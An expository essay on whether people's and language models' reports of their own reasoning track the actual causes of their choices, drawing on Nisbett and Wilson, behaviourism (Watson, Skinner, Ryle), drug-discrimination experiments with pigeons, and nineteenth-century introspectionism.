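# Whether self-reports of reasoning track the processes that produce behaviour

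## What it means for a report of reasoning to track its cause

A verbal report is whatever a reasoner says or writes about its own thinking, choices or actions. For example, a woman whose friend asks why she chose her flat might answer, "I took it because of the light." Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about what such answers are evidence of. She may be describing something that went on in her, or only supposing that it did, as her friend might. The same argument has started over language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they now explain their own answers too.

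When the tenant says "Because of the light", she is reporting why she chose the flat. She could instead have reported what was in her mind at a particular moment, for example by saying "I'm thinking how bright it is in here" while standing in the living room. She could also have told a friend how she reached her decision: she crossed off everything above her budget, then everything too far from work, and compared the two flats that remained. People often ask each other how and why questions. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), opens with a few of them, such as "How did you solve this problem?" and "Why did you take that job?"

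To say what she is thinking, she only has to notice the thought, but to say how she decided, she has to remember a sequence of steps. When she says why she decided, she claims that one thing made a difference to another, which is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Such explanations also tend to come some time after the decision. Introspection means learning about one's own mental states or processes by a route that others do not have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits it to states that are present or only just past, so knowing that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk does not count. By that standard, most explanations of why someone rented a flat cannot be introspection alone.

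The word "because" can introduce different kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an action, reasons that the person took to favour it, and reasons that explain it. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. Nothing justifies the killing, the supposed infidelity favours it in his eyes, and his belief in the infidelity (or his jealousy) explains it. Similarly, a tenant may say she took a flat because of its light. The light may be an excellent reason, and she may have had it in mind as she signed, even if she chose the flat because it was her sixth viewing of the day and she was tired. Researchers who ask whether her report is right are asking about the explanation. If she only meant that the flat is bright and anyone would want it, she has made no causal claim, and it would be unfair to mark her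 wrong.

### Tracking

A report tracks a cause if the report would have been different had the cause been different, while other cues stayed the same. The term goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "truth-tracking" theory of knowledge the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *philosophical explanations* sets out. On that theory a true belief is not enough for knowledge. The belief has to follow the truth through similar situations, so that the person would drop it if it were false. Someone who is right by accident fails, because there is a nearby situation in which she believes the same thing and is wrong. Nozick also kept the person's method of forming the belief constant, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains. With P for the proposition and B for believing it by method M, the condition is

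¬P □→ ¬B(P),

which reads "if P were false, she would not believe P by method M".

Most epistemologists now reject this as a condition on knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the main objection is that, under this condition, a man can know he has hands but cannot know that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. For this report, it matters only whether the tenant's words depend on why she took the flat, and they might do so even if philosophers would hesitate to call the result knowledge.

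The clause about other cues does most of the work. Suppose the flat had been dark. She would not then have said "because of the light", but this proves very little, since anyone can see that a flat is dark. What has to vary is how much the light *counted* in her choice (its attribute weight), while the windows and everything else she could point to stay as they are. Write *w* for that weight and *x* for the visible evidence: the flat is bright, she took it, people generally like bright flats. Her report *r* might depend on both,

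r = f(x, w),

or on the visible evidence alone,

r = g(x).

A change in what moved her can change what she says if her report depends on *w*, but not if it depends only on *x*, however sensibly she reasons from *x*.

Some made-up numbers help. Take 100 tenants who have each just chosen a bright flat, and say that light really decided the matter for 80 of them, while rent or the commute decided it for the other 20. Now imagine that all 100 say "the light", because that is what people say about bright flats. Eighty of them are right, which looks respectable. But

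P(says "light" | light decided it) − P(says "light" | something else did) = 1 − 1 = 0.

These reports do not track at all. The 80 who are right got there in exactly the way the 20 went wrong.

In a second group, tenants say "the light" 90% of the time when it decided their choice and 30% of the time when it did not. The difference is now 0.6, so their reports track the cause to a substantial degree. Yet the number of correct reports is 72 + 14 = 86, only six more than before. Counting correct reports is therefore a poor way to find out whether people have access to the causes of their choices.

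### Correct reports without access

So we can ask about any report both whether it is correct and where it came from. These are the possibilities for the tenant who says "because of the light".

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Read off the process** | The light decided it. She noticed it swaying her and says so. | She noticed something swaying her, but mistook the effect of the high ceiling for the effect of the light. |
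| **Inferred** | The light decided it. She says so because the flat is bright and people like bright flats. | The short commute decided it. She says "the light" because the flat is bright and people like bright flats. |

A report based on observing one's reasoning and a report based on inference can both be correct and use the same words. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people who correctly explain their own judgments have generally inferred the explanation from a causal theory that happens to fit the case. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for such programs, simply because its developers trained it to, without inspecting anything. Lindsey therefore asks for "grounding" as well as accuracy, meaning that the description would change accordingly if the internal state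 were different.

A confabulation is a false explanation that the speaker has made up to fit the situation but sincerely believes, so it is not a lie. It still shows what she believes about herself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed initially treating all self-reports as evidence of what the speaker believes, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this approach to software that puts a model's internal states into words.

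A person may have access to her own reasoning and still be wrong about it. The encyclopedia entry on introspection, adapting a comparison from the philosopher Crispin Wright, likens her to someone holding a kaleidoscope. She is the natural person to ask about its colours, but she may be dazzled, or colour-blind without knowing it, and an engineer could build a device that detects the pattern more reliably from outside. A few mistakes therefore do not show that a speaker lacks access to her own reasoning.

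### Two tests

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a choice, so they have to test reports indirectly. One way is to change a cause and see whether the report changes. Suppose a letting agent shows the same two flats to 200 people, half of whom see the bright flat first and half of whom see it last. If 50 people in the first group choose the bright flat and 70 in the second group do, viewing order has influenced some of the choices. The agent then asks everyone why they chose as they did. If people in both groups mention the light and nobody mentions the order, their reports have left out a cause of some of the choices.

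As a group, the tenants missed the effect of order. The figures suggest that order swayed about 20 in every 100 people, but they do not show which 20, so a particular tenant who says that order made no difference to her may be right. This problem is very common in experiments on people. With a language model, researchers can nearly remove it by asking the same question again with one thing changed. Some uncertainty remains because models usually pick their words partly at random.

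Mentioning something is also different from having used it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images and text, includes instructions that "describing an input is not the same as using it" and that a model should credit an input only if its answer would have differed without it. Similarly, a tenant can talk at length about the windows even if the light didn't affect her decision to rent.

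This method has a gap, though, because a report can change with its cause through evidence in the outside world. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever. He would have said something else had his temperature been normal, so the report does depend on the state of his body, but nobody would call it introspection, because he relies on a cue that anyone in the room can read. Likewise, the tenant might notice that she keeps dragging her chair to the window and conclude that she must have taken the flat for the light, but her friend could have worked that out from the same evidence.

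The observer comparison therefore tests whether a reasoner describes its own process better than an outsider with the same visible evidence. Nisbett and Wilson proposed it as the criterion of awareness, requiring speakers to be more accurate than observers who have only a general description of the situation. In the example of the 100 tenants, a friend who always guesses "the light" scores 80. Tenants show that they know something the friend does not only if they score higher, say 86, and the gap is more than chance. The comparison is meant to detect privileged access, which is information about a reasoner that the reasoner can use but an equally informed outsider cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) explains the idea for machines with the stock example of hunger: you know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face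 or your words.

The "equally informed" condition is hard to meet. The tenant may remember a miserable winter in a basement, and that memory could help her beat her friend without giving her any access to the decision itself. Nisbett and Wilson accept that private facts, such as personal history, what one was attending to and what one intended, will sometimes give the speaker an advantage. So a win for the reasoner is convincing only to the extent that the observer had the same relevant information. A draw is also ambiguous. When the real cause is the obvious one, both will get it right, though the speaker may have introspected while the friend guessed. The informative cases are those in which the obvious cause is not the real one.

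Machines pose the opposite problem, because an outsider with enough equipment can measure everything inside them. Aoki and colleagues therefore limit the outsider to the model's input and output text. Song and colleagues instead limit the outsider's effort. They count a model as introspecting if its method of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

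Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, leave the comparison with an outsider out of their definition. They count a model's report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links the internal state to the report, even if that process runs through the model's own earlier output. They argue that privileged access is contentious in humans too, and that on some accounts people understand themselves with the same everyday psychology they apply to others. That is a fair point about the word "introspection". But Song and colleagues reply that if an outsider could do as well by the same method, asking the reasoner is in practice no better than asking the outsider, which seems right.

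### Reports during and after thinking

The timing of the question matters too. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, call a report concurrent if the person puts information into words while attending to it, and retrospective if she describes her thinking after it is over. A tenant who mutters "big windows, where would the desk go, what is that smell" as she walks round the flat is giving a concurrent report. Six months later she can only give a retrospective one, and she may have forgotten the smell. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people use general theories to fill in what they have forgotten.

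Ericsson and Simon attribute much of the inaccuracy in self-reports to the questions people are asked. Questions about someone's reasons, or her general method over many trials, are often about something she never attended to, so she has to infer an answer. A specific memory is better evidence than agreement with a suggestion. Someone asked whether she broke a problem into smaller goals could say yes without remembering anything. If she immediately names the goals, and they fit the other evidence of how she solved the problem, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them. A tenant could therefore report quite reliably what she was thinking as she looked round the flat, even if she is very poor at explaining why she chose it.

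### Three views of what the speaker is doing

On the behaviourist view developed by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, saying "I think" is itself behaviour, and psychologists should explain it as they explain other behaviour. The phrase describes more behaviour, some of it covert (detectable only by the person doing it), such as silent speech.

Introspectionists hold that a speaker has access to her own mental states that nobody else has, and that her report describes what she finds. She may describe a state badly, but on this view the state still helped to produce her words.

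Nisbett and Wilson defend the inference view, which holds that people explain their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, by applying general theories to visible evidence. On this view, these explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and tend to be wrong otherwise.

These views can be combined. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and doubt only that people can observe the processes behind their judgments. One could consistently believe the tenant about what she is thinking and still treat "because of the light" as a guess. The views conflict most over reports of why. Anyone who thinks introspection extends to causes should expect her to identify them more accurately than a well-briefed friend would, while the inference view predicts that the two would be equally accurate.

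### Language models

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It adds one, then repeats the process with the longer text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples that changes how it responds. Its activations, which Aoki and colleagues treat as the counterpart of brain activity, are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly states what influenced the answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that whether traces are self-reports is an open question. They are hard to classify because the model processes its own trace as it writes,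 so the trace is part of the working as well as a possible description of it. Models also learn from many human accounts of thinking and choosing. Comșa and Shanahan warn that a model can imitate these convincingly without any causal link between its internal state and what the words describe, though they add that the ability to imitate such accounts does not rule out giving genuine ones.

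## The behaviourist view: "I think" reports behaviour

Behaviourism began as a rule about how to do psychology. In the early twentieth century most psychologists studied consciousness, and the American psychologist John B. Watson wanted them to study behaviour instead. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), he wrote that the field's goal was to predict and control behaviour, and that introspection "forms no essential part of its methods". He also told psychologists to "discard all reference to consciousness" (reproduced in New Learning Online's *Watson on the Science of Psychology*).

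Thinking remained a problem for this view because a person can think for an hour without visibly doing anything. Watson proposed that she is talking to herself too quietly for anyone else to hear. In his textbook he stated flatly that thought "is the action of language mechanisms", a line that Otis (1920) quoted to attack it. Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, withdrew the line, blamed his "loose way of writing", and said that people think with the whole body. He was convinced, for instance, that deaf people who sign think partly with their hands. He still used "thinking" for all subvocal behaviour, from silently reciting a limerick to planning tomorrow, and he counted a shrug as verbal if it replaced a word.

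The introspectionist E. B. Titchener asked how a behaviourist could know that thinking happens, since he cannot directly observe it. Watson replied that he inferred it. Suppose Watson gives a friend a cigarette case with a secret catch, watches him fiddle with it for two minutes, and then leaves him alone. If the friend comes out half an hour later with the case open and unscratched, Watson can reasonably infer that he kept fiddling. Similarly, someone who sits still for an hour and then gives a good answer to a hard question has probably spent the hour silently doing what people do when they think aloud.

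To learn more about thinking, Watson preferred to have people think aloud. A friend staying with him kept passing a shallow nickel pan with a curved end, mounted on an adjustable stand, and Watson asked him to work out aloud what it was. The friend said it looked like an invalid's table but would never hold a tray of dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was an inventor, though the man looked more like a prize-fighter, and whether the pan was for weighing a baby, but the landlord had no baby. On the third morning he saw that the curve would fit a person's neck, remembered that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser, and had the answer. Watson thought this was very like a rat learning a maze, with its false starts and returns to the beginning. He treated the friend's words as the thinking itself, done aloud, rather than as a description of thinking that lay behind them.

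### Skinner: private, but still behaviour

*Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* doubts that anyone still holds Watson's views, but psychologists continue to work in the tradition of B. F. Skinner. Skinner came to the field through Watson's book *Behaviorism*, according to *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*. Watson said that behaviourists ignore mental states as chemists ignore alchemy, but Skinner thought that aches and silent remarks were real and that a science of behaviour had to explain them. "My toothache is just as physical as my typewriter, though not public," he wrote in a 1945 essay excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*.

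Skinner used "private event" to mean a stimulus or response inside the skin that only one person can respond to directly. In *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental*, Moore (2001) divides these events into bodily stimulation, such as an ache, and covert behaviour, such as silent speech. In *Behaviorism at fifty*, Skinner (1984) argued that science can deal with private events without assuming that they have a special nature or that people know them in a special way. Some are private only because we lack the equipment for others to observe them. For example, an instrument that picked up slight movements of the speech organs would make silent speech public.

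Skinner rejected the further idea that people inspect mental objects, such as images and ideas. On that view, someone who looks at a rainbow takes in a copy of it and sees the copy. Skinner (1989), in *The Origins of Cognitive Thought*, objected that she would still have to see the copy, so the copy explains nothing. He regarded seeing as something a person does, and thought she could do it when the object was absent. A tenant who pictures her desk by the window of an empty flat is doing some of what she would do if the desk were there. If she says "I can just see my desk there", she is reporting behaviour of her own that nobody else can observe. Skinner's behaviourism therefore distinguishes behaviour from mental states, largely regardless of whether something happens inside or outside the skin.

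### Teaching words for what nobody else can observe

Even if private events are ordinary physical events, it is hard to see how people learn to talk about them. Skinner (1945), in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, treated this as a question about teaching. A child learns "red" because adults approve when she says it of red things and not otherwise. Their approval is reinforcement, a consequence that makes a response more likely in future. This method works only if both the adult and the child can see the colour. It also works for "My tooth is broken", an example from *Private Events in a Natural Science* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), a chapter Skinner first published in 1953. But a parent who wants to teach "My tooth aches" cannot observe the ache. Skinner described four ways round this problem.

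Parents can teach a child to report a private event by relying on what usually accompanies it. For example, when a girl cuts her knee, her father sees the cut and teaches her to say "That hurts". Skinner compared this to a blind man learning the names of objects on a tray from a sighted teacher. The teacher identifies the objects by sight and the man by touch, and the lesson succeeds because how an object looks corresponds to how it feels.

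According to Skinner, people more commonly go by what the sufferer does. When she puts her hand to her jaw, groans and pulls a face, they infer a toothache and supply the word. They will sometimes be wrong, because people can groan for other reasons.

A speaker can also learn words for her own public behaviour and later apply them when only the private part occurs. She learns to say "I'm going home" when everyone can see her leaving. Leaving also produces sensations that only she has. If some of these occur while she is still in her chair, she may say "I was on the point of going home". "I said to myself" probably comes from "I said to him" in the same way. Moore lists only three routes and omits this one.

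Finally, a word for something public can spread to something private that resembles it. People call a pain "sharp" because it is like the pain that sharp objects cause. Skinner pointed out that "agony" once meant struggling or wrestling, and that people extended it to other things that felt the same. He thought the vocabulary of emotion was almost entirely metaphorical. The weakness is that a word may spread because of an irrelevant resemblance.

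Skinner offered this list as exhaustive, and concluded that words for private events could never become as precise as words for colours. It is worth being careful about why. Imagine a boy who feels hungry 50 times and sick 50 times, and whose mother, judging from his face, supplies the right word on 40 occasions out of each 50. The difference that matters is

P(hears "hungry" | hungry) − P(hears "hungry" | sick) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

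Her mistakes will slow the boy's learning but need not stop it. Skinner said that the connection between public and private need not be invariable. But if hunger and sickness look exactly alike from outside, she is right only half the time. The difference then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the boy can't learn from her which word goes with which feeling, however long they keep at it. Occasional errors therefore do much less damage than the lack of any public sign to tell the feelings apart. Two adults could also use the same word for rather different feelings and never find out.

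Skinner also concluded that a speaker cannot clearly "know himself", if knowing means responding differently to different things. I suspect many readers will feel that this goes too far, and Skinner's own chapter contains a reason to agree with them. He assumed that people generally do not distinguish between inner events until something forces them to. But he also noted that someone throwing a ball learns to time her movements by sensations from her own arm, and she learns this by throwing, without any help from a community. A boy who eats when he is hungry and refuses food when he is sick may already be distinguishing the two feelings, in which case his mother only has to attach a word to each. How imprecise the vocabulary for inner events must be depends on how many such distinctions people make before anyone teaches them to talk.

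### Pigeons that signalled which drug they had received

If the trouble is that the teacher cannot tell what the learner feels, a teacher who could control the feeling should get much better results. Lubinski and Thompson tried this with pigeons in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States* (1987), using drugs to produce the private events. They describe the design more fully in *Species and individual differences in communication based on private states* (1993).

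The experimenters injected three birds with cocaine, the sedative pentobarbital or salt water. Each bird then spent 20 minutes in a dark chamber while the drug took effect. When the lights came on, it had to peck one of three keys, which stood for "stimulant", "depressant" and "no drug". A correct peck set off a flashing blue light, which meant that the bird could now get food or water. After a wrong peck, the lights dimmed for four seconds and the trial began again. They trained the birds both hungry and thirsty so that neither need would become part of the cue. After about ten months of training, six days a week, the birds reached 90% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

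Two other pigeons learned to be listeners. A listener would peck a key labelled "How do you feel?", which lit up the first bird's keys, and then a "Thank you" key, which rewarded the first bird and displayed its answer. The listener then earned food by pecking the symbol for the matching drug. Nobody supposed that the birds understood the labels, which were for human readers. On the first trial of each session, both birds were correct between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the condition.

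The results with drugs new to the birds were more interesting. After amphetamine they pecked "stimulant", and after chlordiazepoxide, a tranquilliser, they pecked "depressant". The pairs were right in 84% to 92% of these exchanges. Lubinski and Thompson compare this to a person describing an unfamiliar mixture of feelings in familiar words. The birds still signalled accurately 83% to 100% of the time on days when they had eaten and drunk freely and the blue light was their only reward.

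These signals track their cause in the relevant sense, because the pecks changed when the experimenters changed the drug and kept the injection, the chamber and the keys the same. But the birds may not have been responding to anything like a feeling. Cocaine and a sedative also alter how an animal moves, and a pigeon might learn to respond to its own restlessness or sluggishness, which a person watching it could perhaps have used too. The experiment did not compare the bird with such an observer, so it is not evidence of privileged access. Lubinski and Thompson also see no reason to think that the pecks depended mainly on their effect on the other bird, as what a person confides to a friend presumably depends on its effect on the friend.

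Humans learn words for feelings through the imperfect training that Skinner described, yet they do surprisingly well at a similar task. Lubinski and Thompson cite research using a questionnaire of 550 true-or-false items, such as "my nose itches" and "I feel like joking with someone". People on cocaine answer much as people on amphetamine do, and people on barbiturates answer much as people on chlordiazepoxide-type tranquillisers do. These groupings closely match those that animals make in experiments with keys and levers. Everyday vocabulary therefore seems precise enough to separate broad kinds of bodily state. This is some evidence that people can report how they feel, but little evidence that they can report why they did something, because neither the pigeons nor the people had to explain a choice.

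### "I think he is wrong"

In 1989 Skinner suggested that people say "I think he is wrong" when they are not quite ready to say "He is wrong". On this reading, "I think" marks a weaker response, and the remark is still about the other person. This is simpler than taking "I think" to add a second fact, about the speaker's mind, as it seems to do. The same goes for "I think this is the way" and "This is the way".

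Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) calls words that comment on the speaker's other words "autoclitics". A speaker who adds "I think", "I'm told" or "I'm certain" helps the listener decide how far to rely on the rest. The 1953 chapter makes the same point about perception. Someone who says "I see a rainbow" tells listeners the source of her information, and they treat her statement differently from "They say there is a rainbow". Adults teach "I see" by checking that the child can tell things apart. If a boy claims to see the bird in the bush, they ask him what kind it is and accept the claim only if he gets it right.

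This account fits much of ordinary talk. When a colleague says "I think the meeting is at three", her listeners learn little about her inner life, but they know to check the time. The account also makes the accuracy of "I think" testable. If it is right, a speaker will use the phrase when she would readily back down and drop it when she would bet on what she says. She need not observe her own hesitation to do this. A wavering voice can reveal a speaker's uncertainty even if she doesn't notice it, and "I think" could sometimes be a symptom of the same kind.

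The weak-response analysis does not fit every use of "I think." "I thought he was wrong, but he was right" is not a cautious way of saying that he was wrong. Someone who says "I think he's wrong, and I have never been surer of anything" is not hedging either. A behaviourist has to say that these sentences describe something the speaker did or was inclined to do, such as disagreeing under her breath. That may be true, but it is a different analysis, and it again relies on private events.

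Skinner also used "thinking" for activity that makes other behaviour possible, such as looking up a friend's number in order to telephone her. He supported this with etymology, noting that "ponder", "deliberate" and "examine" all once meant to weigh, and that "calculation" comes from the pebbles people used for counting. He accepted that weighing evidence differs from weighing potatoes, but said the word applies to both because each turns one kind of thing into another, potatoes into a number and evidence into a verdict. The etymology is good evidence of where people got their words for thinking, but much weaker evidence of what they now use those words to report.

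### Thoughts as effects

Skinner rejected the usual view that people think first and then act because of what they thought. In *Verbal Behavior* he wrote that thought is "not some mysterious process responsible for behavior but the very behavior itself", according to an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2026). In his view a private event is at most one link in a causal chain, and usually it isn't a link at all. For example, a man hears the dinner bell, thinks of dinner, and salivates. Skinner saw no evidence that the thought made the man's mouth water, since the bell and his past meals could account for both the thought and the salivation.

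Part of Skinner's argument is that inner causes leave an explanation unfinished. If a man hits someone because he is angry, we still have to ask what made him angry. But anger that has a cause can still contribute to the hitting, just as a domino knocked over by another can knock over the next. Skinner himself allowed that people solve problems by talking to themselves and that this silent talk can guide what they do next. The safer conclusion is that an explanation should never end with a thought, and that we have to settle case by case whether a particular thought contributed to a particular action.

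If he was right about the tenant, her thought "how bright it is" did nothing to make her sign the lease, but her report of the thought could still be useful. If the light caused both the thought and her decision to sign, the thought is evidence that the light was having an effect, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. But the light could also have produced the thought in someone who signed because of the rent.

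### What follows for stated reasons

Skinner held that people's contact with events in their own bodies gives them no "inside information" about the causes of their behaviour. He suggested in the 1953 chapter that when people answer "Why did you do that?", they usually cite outside circumstances that others could also observe, as in "I generally take the early train because it is less crowded". Their one advantage is that they usually know more of their own history than others do.

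In the earlier notation, with *w* for the weight of the light and *x* for the visible evidence, add *h* for what the tenant has observed of her own past, including any silent remarks she remembers. On Skinner's account her report is

r = g(x, h),

and *w* makes a difference to it only through whatever traces it has left in *x* and *h*. If Skinner was right, the friends who scored 80 against the tenants' 86 in the earlier example should catch up once they know about the tenants' previous flats and whatever the tenants muttered to themselves on the stairs. An introspectionist who believes that people can observe the causes of their choices would expect some of the gap to remain. In practice a behaviourist could always blame a remaining gap on some piece of history that the friend lacked.

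The account also implies that some causes should be easier to report than others. Someone who loses her temper just after a child is rude to her can hardly miss the connection. But reinforcement often works slowly, and Skinner noted that people see the consequences of their behaviour without seeing how these change them. A woman who goes to one café more and more often because the staff laugh at her jokes may sincerely say she goes for the coffee. Skinner concluded that why people do what they do is largely beyond the reach of introspection. We would therefore expect people to be better at saying what they did, which others have often checked, than at saying why.

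Stated reasons also have their own consequences. Someone who says she has a headache gets out of an unpleasant job, and nobody can prove her wrong. Skinner thought people also had many reasons to distort what they told themselves. So a stated reason might depend more on how well listeners have received it in the past than on the choice it is meant to explain.

### Ryle, Rachlin and Baum

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a related position by looking at how people use words. As Moore explains, Ryle thought that words such as "believe" refer to public behaviour or to dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. He called it a category mistake to look for a belief behind the behaviour. His example was a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that people find out about themselves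 much as they find out about others. He thought a speaker is usually better informed about what she is doing than others are because she is in a very good position to know, and he saw no need for a special inner sense. The psychologist Daryl Bem later based a theory of how people learn their own attitudes on a similar idea.

Skinner, unlike Ryle, accepted that some words refer to private events. Moore asks whether someone who pities a man with toothache is pitying him for holding his cheek, and the answer is surely no. Skinner can easily explain this, because on his account there is an ache and the man's report responds to it.

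Some later behaviourists thought that Skinner had conceded too much. The psychologist Howard Rachlin identified mental states with patterns of overt behaviour that extend over long periods. On that view, a woman's belief that her brother is unreliable consists in her checking his stories, never lending him money and booking the restaurant herself. A momentary thought is at most a small part of the belief. Her husband, who has watched her do this for years, could therefore know what she believes better than she does.

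Baum, in *Behaviorism, Private Events, and the Molar View of Behavior*, calls private events a trivial idea, irrelevant to accounts of behaviour. He thinks behaviourism matters for its rejection of dualism, the division of the world into an inner and an outer realm, and he sees behaviour as an organism's dealings with its environment over time. In a reply to critics, Baum (2011) adds that events nobody can measure do not improve understanding and can easily cause confusion. To explain why the tenant took the flat, he would look at her weeks of searching and years of renting, not at what she silently said as she picked up the pen.

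This may well be sound advice on how to explain her choice. The pigeon results do not refute it, since Baum can say that the injections, which anyone could measure, controlled the pecking. But it does little to help establish whether her reports are accurate. When she says that she was thinking about the deposit as she signed, she is either right or wrong about that moment, and her rental history will not show which.

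### Knowing one's thoughts without watching oneself

A woman can sit still with her eyes shut and know that she thinks her landlord is a crook, without having watched herself do anything. This is a serious difficulty for the view that people learn what they think from their public behaviour. Ryle could answer that she finds herself ready to call him a crook if someone asks, but she seems to know what she thinks before anyone has asked or she has said a word.

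Skinner's version has a better reply, which is that a tenant can often say what she thinks of her landlord without observing herself. She considers the landlord, who kept her deposit and lied about the boiler, and is inclined to say "He's a crook", or "I think he's a crook" if she is less confident. Gareth Evans, a philosopher who was not a behaviourist, made a similar point about belief. At other times she reports something that has just happened, such as "I was thinking about the deposit". Then she is responding to her own silent speech, and she doesn't have to watch herself to do so, just as she doesn't have to look at her arm to know that it is raised.

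The reply works, but it depends on there being covert behaviour for the woman to respond to, and Skinner admitted that this idea was easy to misuse. If "I was on the point of going home" reports a covert response of going home, it is hard to say what that response could be, since a person sitting in a chair cannot perform a small-scale version of walking home. Late in life, as Moore notes, Skinner allowed that some thinking might involve no muscles at all. He saw no reason not to call the activity of the nerves that lead to muscles "behaviour" as well. An introspectionist could then fairly ask what was still in dispute. Both sides would agree that something happens in the woman, that she can report it without watching herself, and that other people cannot detect it without instruments. They would differ over whether to call it a response or a mental state.

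They would still disagree about whether she can tell in the same way *why* she thinks so. Her certainty that she thinks the landlord is a crook does not settle that. She may have no idea that she disliked him from the first day because he sounded like her old headmaster.

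## The introspectionist view: "I think" reports an inner state

Introspectionists think that "I think" often reports something the speaker knows without working it out from her own behaviour. For example, a woman with a tune going round in her head can name it and notice that it keeps stopping at the same bar, even though she isn't humming or tapping her foot.

Mental arithmetic makes a stronger case because it has steps. Two people might multiply 17 by 6 in different ways, one by adding 60 and 42 and the other by subtracting 18 from 20 × 6. If both sit still and say "102", an observer couldn't tell which method either used, but each of them can say straight away. Even Ryle accepted that there are "silent soliloquies" that outsiders cannot detect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

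Researchers can sometimes check such reports. In a 1978 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton and Sanford asked people whether pairs of letters, such as MO and RP, were in alphabetical order, and then how they had decided. When people said they just knew, they had answered quickly, however far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, such as "L, M, N, O", they had taken longer the more letters they reported. The simplest explanation seems to be that they were aware of reciting the letters, though a sceptic could reply that they noticed how slow they had been and guessed that they must have been reciting.

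Some philosophers have also claimed certainty. Descartes found that he could not doubt that he was thinking, and someone who thinks "I am thinking of a banana" can hardly be wrong, because she has to think of a banana to think it. But thinking it makes it true, so she learns nothing from it about what was going on in her mind beforehand, and she has no similar guarantee of being right when she reports how she did a sum.

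### Comte's objection

In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that nobody can observe their own reasoning. A thinker "cannot divide himself into two", he wrote, so that one half reasons while the other half watches. Comte allowed that people might observe their own passions, since he believed that passion and observation had separate organs in the body, but observing the intellect would require the same organ that was doing the reasoning. He also mocked the advice to shut out all distractions, including intellectual work, before looking inward, because anyone who followed it would be observing an intellect that had stopped working. The American psychologist William James quoted the passage at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) because it had become almost classical.

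John Stuart Mill replied that people can attend to several things at once, though less well to each, so observing one's own thinking is difficult but not impossible. They rarely need to do it while thinking, because they can study a thought from memory just after it has passed. The woman who multiplied 17 by 6 can finish the sum and then say how she did it. Mill also asked what Comte would use instead. Comte's answer was a reformed phrenology, the theory that different mental faculties belong to different regions of the brain. Mill pointed out that nobody could match faculties to regions by examining only the regions.

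James agreed with Mill but conceded more to Comte. He thought that saying "I feel tired" puts a person in a new state, that of saying she feels tired, and slightly weakens the feeling itself. He therefore held that all introspection is retrospection and can go wrong, as any observation can. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano had held that people perceive their own mental states infallibly. James answered that if having feelings were enough, "babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones". A psychologist must also name and compare her feelings, and she can make mistakes in doing so. His remedy was to let later observations correct earlier ones, as in other sciences.

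Remembering a sum cannot disrupt it once it is finished, which answers Comte's practical worry that observing a thought disrupts it. He could still object that a memory is also in the mind now, and that someone has to observe it. But this objection assumes that the mind has only one organ to think and observe with, which is hard to believe of a brain, where many processes run at once.

James did not extend his confidence to causes. For example, he thought nobody can be sure for what motive they perform many of their own actions, "or if for any motive at all".

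### Wundt's and Titchener's observers

Introspection was the core tool of the new science of psychology in the late nineteenth century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and its advocates wrote rules for how to do it. Wilhelm Wundt, who ran the best-known laboratory, in Leipzig, distrusted introspection that relied on memory, because observers may forget parts of an experience or mix in things they merely associate with it. He preferred to have people observe experiences as they happened, but only simple ones that attention would not change much. Seeing red, he thought, is much the same whether or not you also notice that you are seeing it.

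Wundt's observers therefore answered narrow questions, such as whether two lights looked equally bright. They also needed a lot of practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reportedly gave no credit to anyone who had done fewer than 50,000 trials. For more complicated thinking, he recommended studying language, myth and culture instead.

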